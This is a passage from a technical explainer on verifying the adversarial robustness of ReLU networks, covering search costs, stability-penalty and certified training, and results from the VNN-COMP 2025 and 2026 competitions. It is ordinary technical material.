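Between these values, the search must finish some of the copies by splitting, and each finished copy raises the bound by only ε. The table gives the number of leaves in the smallest possible tree and how long the search would take for 80 ReLUs at a million leaves per second.

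| ε | Leaves, 40 ReLUs | Leaves, 80 ReLUs | Time, 80 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1 | 1 | instant |
| 0.11 | 729 | 177,147 | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.13 | 4.8 million | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 265 days |
| 0.14 | 387 million | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,600 years |
| 0.16 | attack at the root | attack at the root | instant |

At ε = 0.16, the relaxation reaches its minimum where every pᵢ equals ε, and this input is a real attack.

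Trained networks have a similar hard range, from the largest ε that the root bound can prove safe to the smallest ε that allows an attack. This range can be wide. On small digit classifiers with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best fast bounds of the time could prove safety for less than half the distance to the nearest attack. In a trained network, a larger ε usually also makes more ReLUs unstable, so the change can be even steeper than in the table.

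### Training for stability

Xiao and colleagues made networks easier to search by penalising unstable ReLUs during training. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l).

If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If they have opposite signs and are not too small, the penalty is close to 1. For example, a range from 1 to 3 gives −0.999, and a range from −2 to 2 gives 0.995. The ranges come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to use in training. Interval arithmetic can label a stable ReLU unstable but never the reverse, so the penalty covers every unstable ReLU.

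They added this penalty to a digit classifier after several simpler changes. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The times include the search but not the time spent computing ranges.

| Training, MNIST at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable ReLUs | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| Penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22 s |
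| Tiny weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 12 s |
| ReLUs that rarely switch made linear | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| Stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour per image. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes each.

Setting tiny weights to zero nearly halved the search time but left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged. The search was faster because fewer non-zero weights make each linear program smaller. In Tjeng and colleagues' single-layer network of 500 ReLUs, setting 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero also cut the average time, from 312 to 70 seconds, while the ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

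On MNIST, the stability penalty lowered accuracy by 0.26 percentage points. A stronger penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs to 16% of the number without a penalty and made the search 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

The tradeoff was worse on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, the penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27% but lowered accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. The verifier and PGD together bound the truly robust share between 7.09% and 31.28% without the penalty, and between 20.27% and 22.74% with it. The penalty made robustness easier to prove, but these ranges overlap, so they don't show whether it increased or reduced robustness itself.

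A verifier can be slow even when its search is fast. For a larger digit classifier trained with the penalty, Xiao and colleagues report that computing the ranges took 157 seconds and the search then took 0.27 seconds on average.

### Later certified training

Certified training aims to make a network provably robust by including a bound on the worst-case loss in the training objective. One recent method, MTL-IBP, combines the loss under attack with a bound from interval arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images.

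| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

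This is a large advance on 2018, when the CIFAR-10 network trained with the stability penalty had an accuracy of 61.12% and was proved robust at 2/255 on 45.93% of inputs. The networks, training and verifier have all changed since then, so the gain is not due to training alone.

Robust networks are still much less accurate than ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which get more than 95% of images right, compared with about 84% for the standard network at 2/255 and 57% at 8/255. The search had fewer time-outs on the networks for 8/255 than on those for 2/255, even though the perturbation sets at 8/255 are much larger. Stronger training for provable robustness probably leaves less for the search to do.

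Time-outs can also make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. At 2/255, the robust share of inputs lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one, so either could be more robust.

### Linear regions

The search might be easy if a trained network has few linear regions. Lim and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick that bounds the number of regions, averaged over random weights. The bound is exponential only in the number of inputs or ReLUs, whichever is smaller. The collision-avoidance networks have 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, so the smaller number is 5.

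This limit helps much less for images. A digit image has 784 pixels, so with 121 unstable ReLUs the limit is no lower than the 2¹²¹ patterns we get by counting those ReLUs.

GeoCert solved roughly 3,300 optimisation problems per image on the network with three layers of 20 ReLUs, which gives some idea of how many regions lie close to an image. It visited at most a few thousand regions, out of up to 2⁶⁰ activation patterns, and still took minutes per image.

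A tree search can discard many regions at once. Each copied pair divides its square of inputs into four regions, so 40 copies give 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, regions. At ε = 0.09, a single bound is enough to discard them all. But having few regions does not guarantee a small tree, because the search may have to split an empty node several times before the relaxation shows that it is empty.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

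The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the broadest picture of current verifiers. The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues ranked thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck was a new tool that two developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It scored 2,279 points on the main set of benchmarks, compared with 2,344 for α,β-CROWN.

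In both years, teams chose from the same three types of rented machine, two of which had a GPU. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally may total at most six hours.

The following table compares α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD, computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. The average limit is the benchmark's total time divided by its number of tasks.

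| Benchmark | Tasks | Average limit | α,β-CROWN: proved / attacked / undecided | SuperSimple: proved / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 127 / 33 / 40 | 0 / 33 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 139 / 38 / 23 | 0 / 35 |
| cora (digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10) | 180 | 30 s | 25 / 127 / 28 | 21 / 126 |
| malbeware (malware) | 150 | 100 s | 121 / 29 / 0 | 120 / 29 |
| challenging_certified_training | 60 | 360 s | 27 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 11 |
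| relusplitter | 120 | 180 s | 96 / 24 / 0 | 28 / 24 |
| sat_relu | 100 | 100 s | 50 / 50 / 0 | 31 / 34 |

α,β-CROWN left 20% of the CIFAR-100 tasks undecided, 12% of those on Tiny ImageNet and 37% of those in challenging_certified_training. On the image benchmarks, SuperSimple found nearly as many attacks as α,β-CROWN, so the more elaborate program gained mainly in proofs.

The SoundnessBench benchmark is the exception, because its designers hid attacks where PGD has trouble finding them. SuperSimple found none of these attacks, PyRAT found 7, Vibecheck found 39, and α,β-CROWN found 45 but also gave one incorrect answer.

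### How the choice of tasks affects the results

These shares do not describe typical images, because the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks exclude every image that basic CROWN could prove safe. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also deliberately keeps attackable images as about 18% of its tasks, to catch tools that wrongly report them as safe.

The tasks in challenging_certified_training come from the six MTL-IBP networks above. For each network, the proposer selected two images that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out. Probably no more than half of each network's ten tasks are easy. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of the selected tasks, compared with 95% of all 60,000 images in the original runs, though those runs also had a longer time limit.

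Filtering can also hide wrong proofs. For a benchmark of small vision transformers, the proposers removed nearly all images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool produced an attack, so the competition had no way to detect a false proof. ACT's result might be a real advance, but it should be treated with caution because ACT settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 tasks and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

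### Hard by construction

The sat_relu benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as the NP-hardness proofs do. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Each network has one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the largest can have 700. Half the formulas can be satisfied, and their satisfying assignments are the attacks.

Four tools solved all 100 tasks. Although satisfiability is NP-hard, not every formula of this size is difficult, and modern solvers easily handle random formulas with 100 variables. The results show how much harder it is to prove that no attack exists than to find one. NNV and its successor n2v each found all 50 attacks but proved none of the other 50 networks safe.

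The relusplitter benchmark tests the effect of unstable ReLUs more directly. It rewrites a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable but every output stays the same. For instance, a ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 simply outputs z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both its ReLUs are unstable. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, and gives the rewritten ones three times as long. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 tasks. Bright, another branch-and-bound verifier, found all 24 attacks but proved only 58 of the 96 safe cases. Extra unstable ReLUs can therefore be manageable for the strongest tools, at least in networks that were fairly small to begin with.

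The tools have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks. The original runs on these 300-ReLU networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

### The largest networks

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLUs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 tasks safe, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per task.

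Verifying a network as large as VGG16 is feasible partly because some of the tasks change only a few pixels. Each unit in the first layer sees a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million ReLUs, and at most 1,600 ReLUs in the second layer. The affected area grows with depth, but most ReLUs in the early layers keep their original values and are therefore stable before the verifier computes any bounds. Other tasks allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Those tasks are feasible only if the bounds stay tight enough despite the size of the network, which requires a small ε or a large safety margin.

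The networks in the harder image benchmarks are much smaller than VGG16. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN still left 77 of their 200 tasks undecided at ε = 1/255. Large open-weight language models now have a trillion parameters or more, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers.
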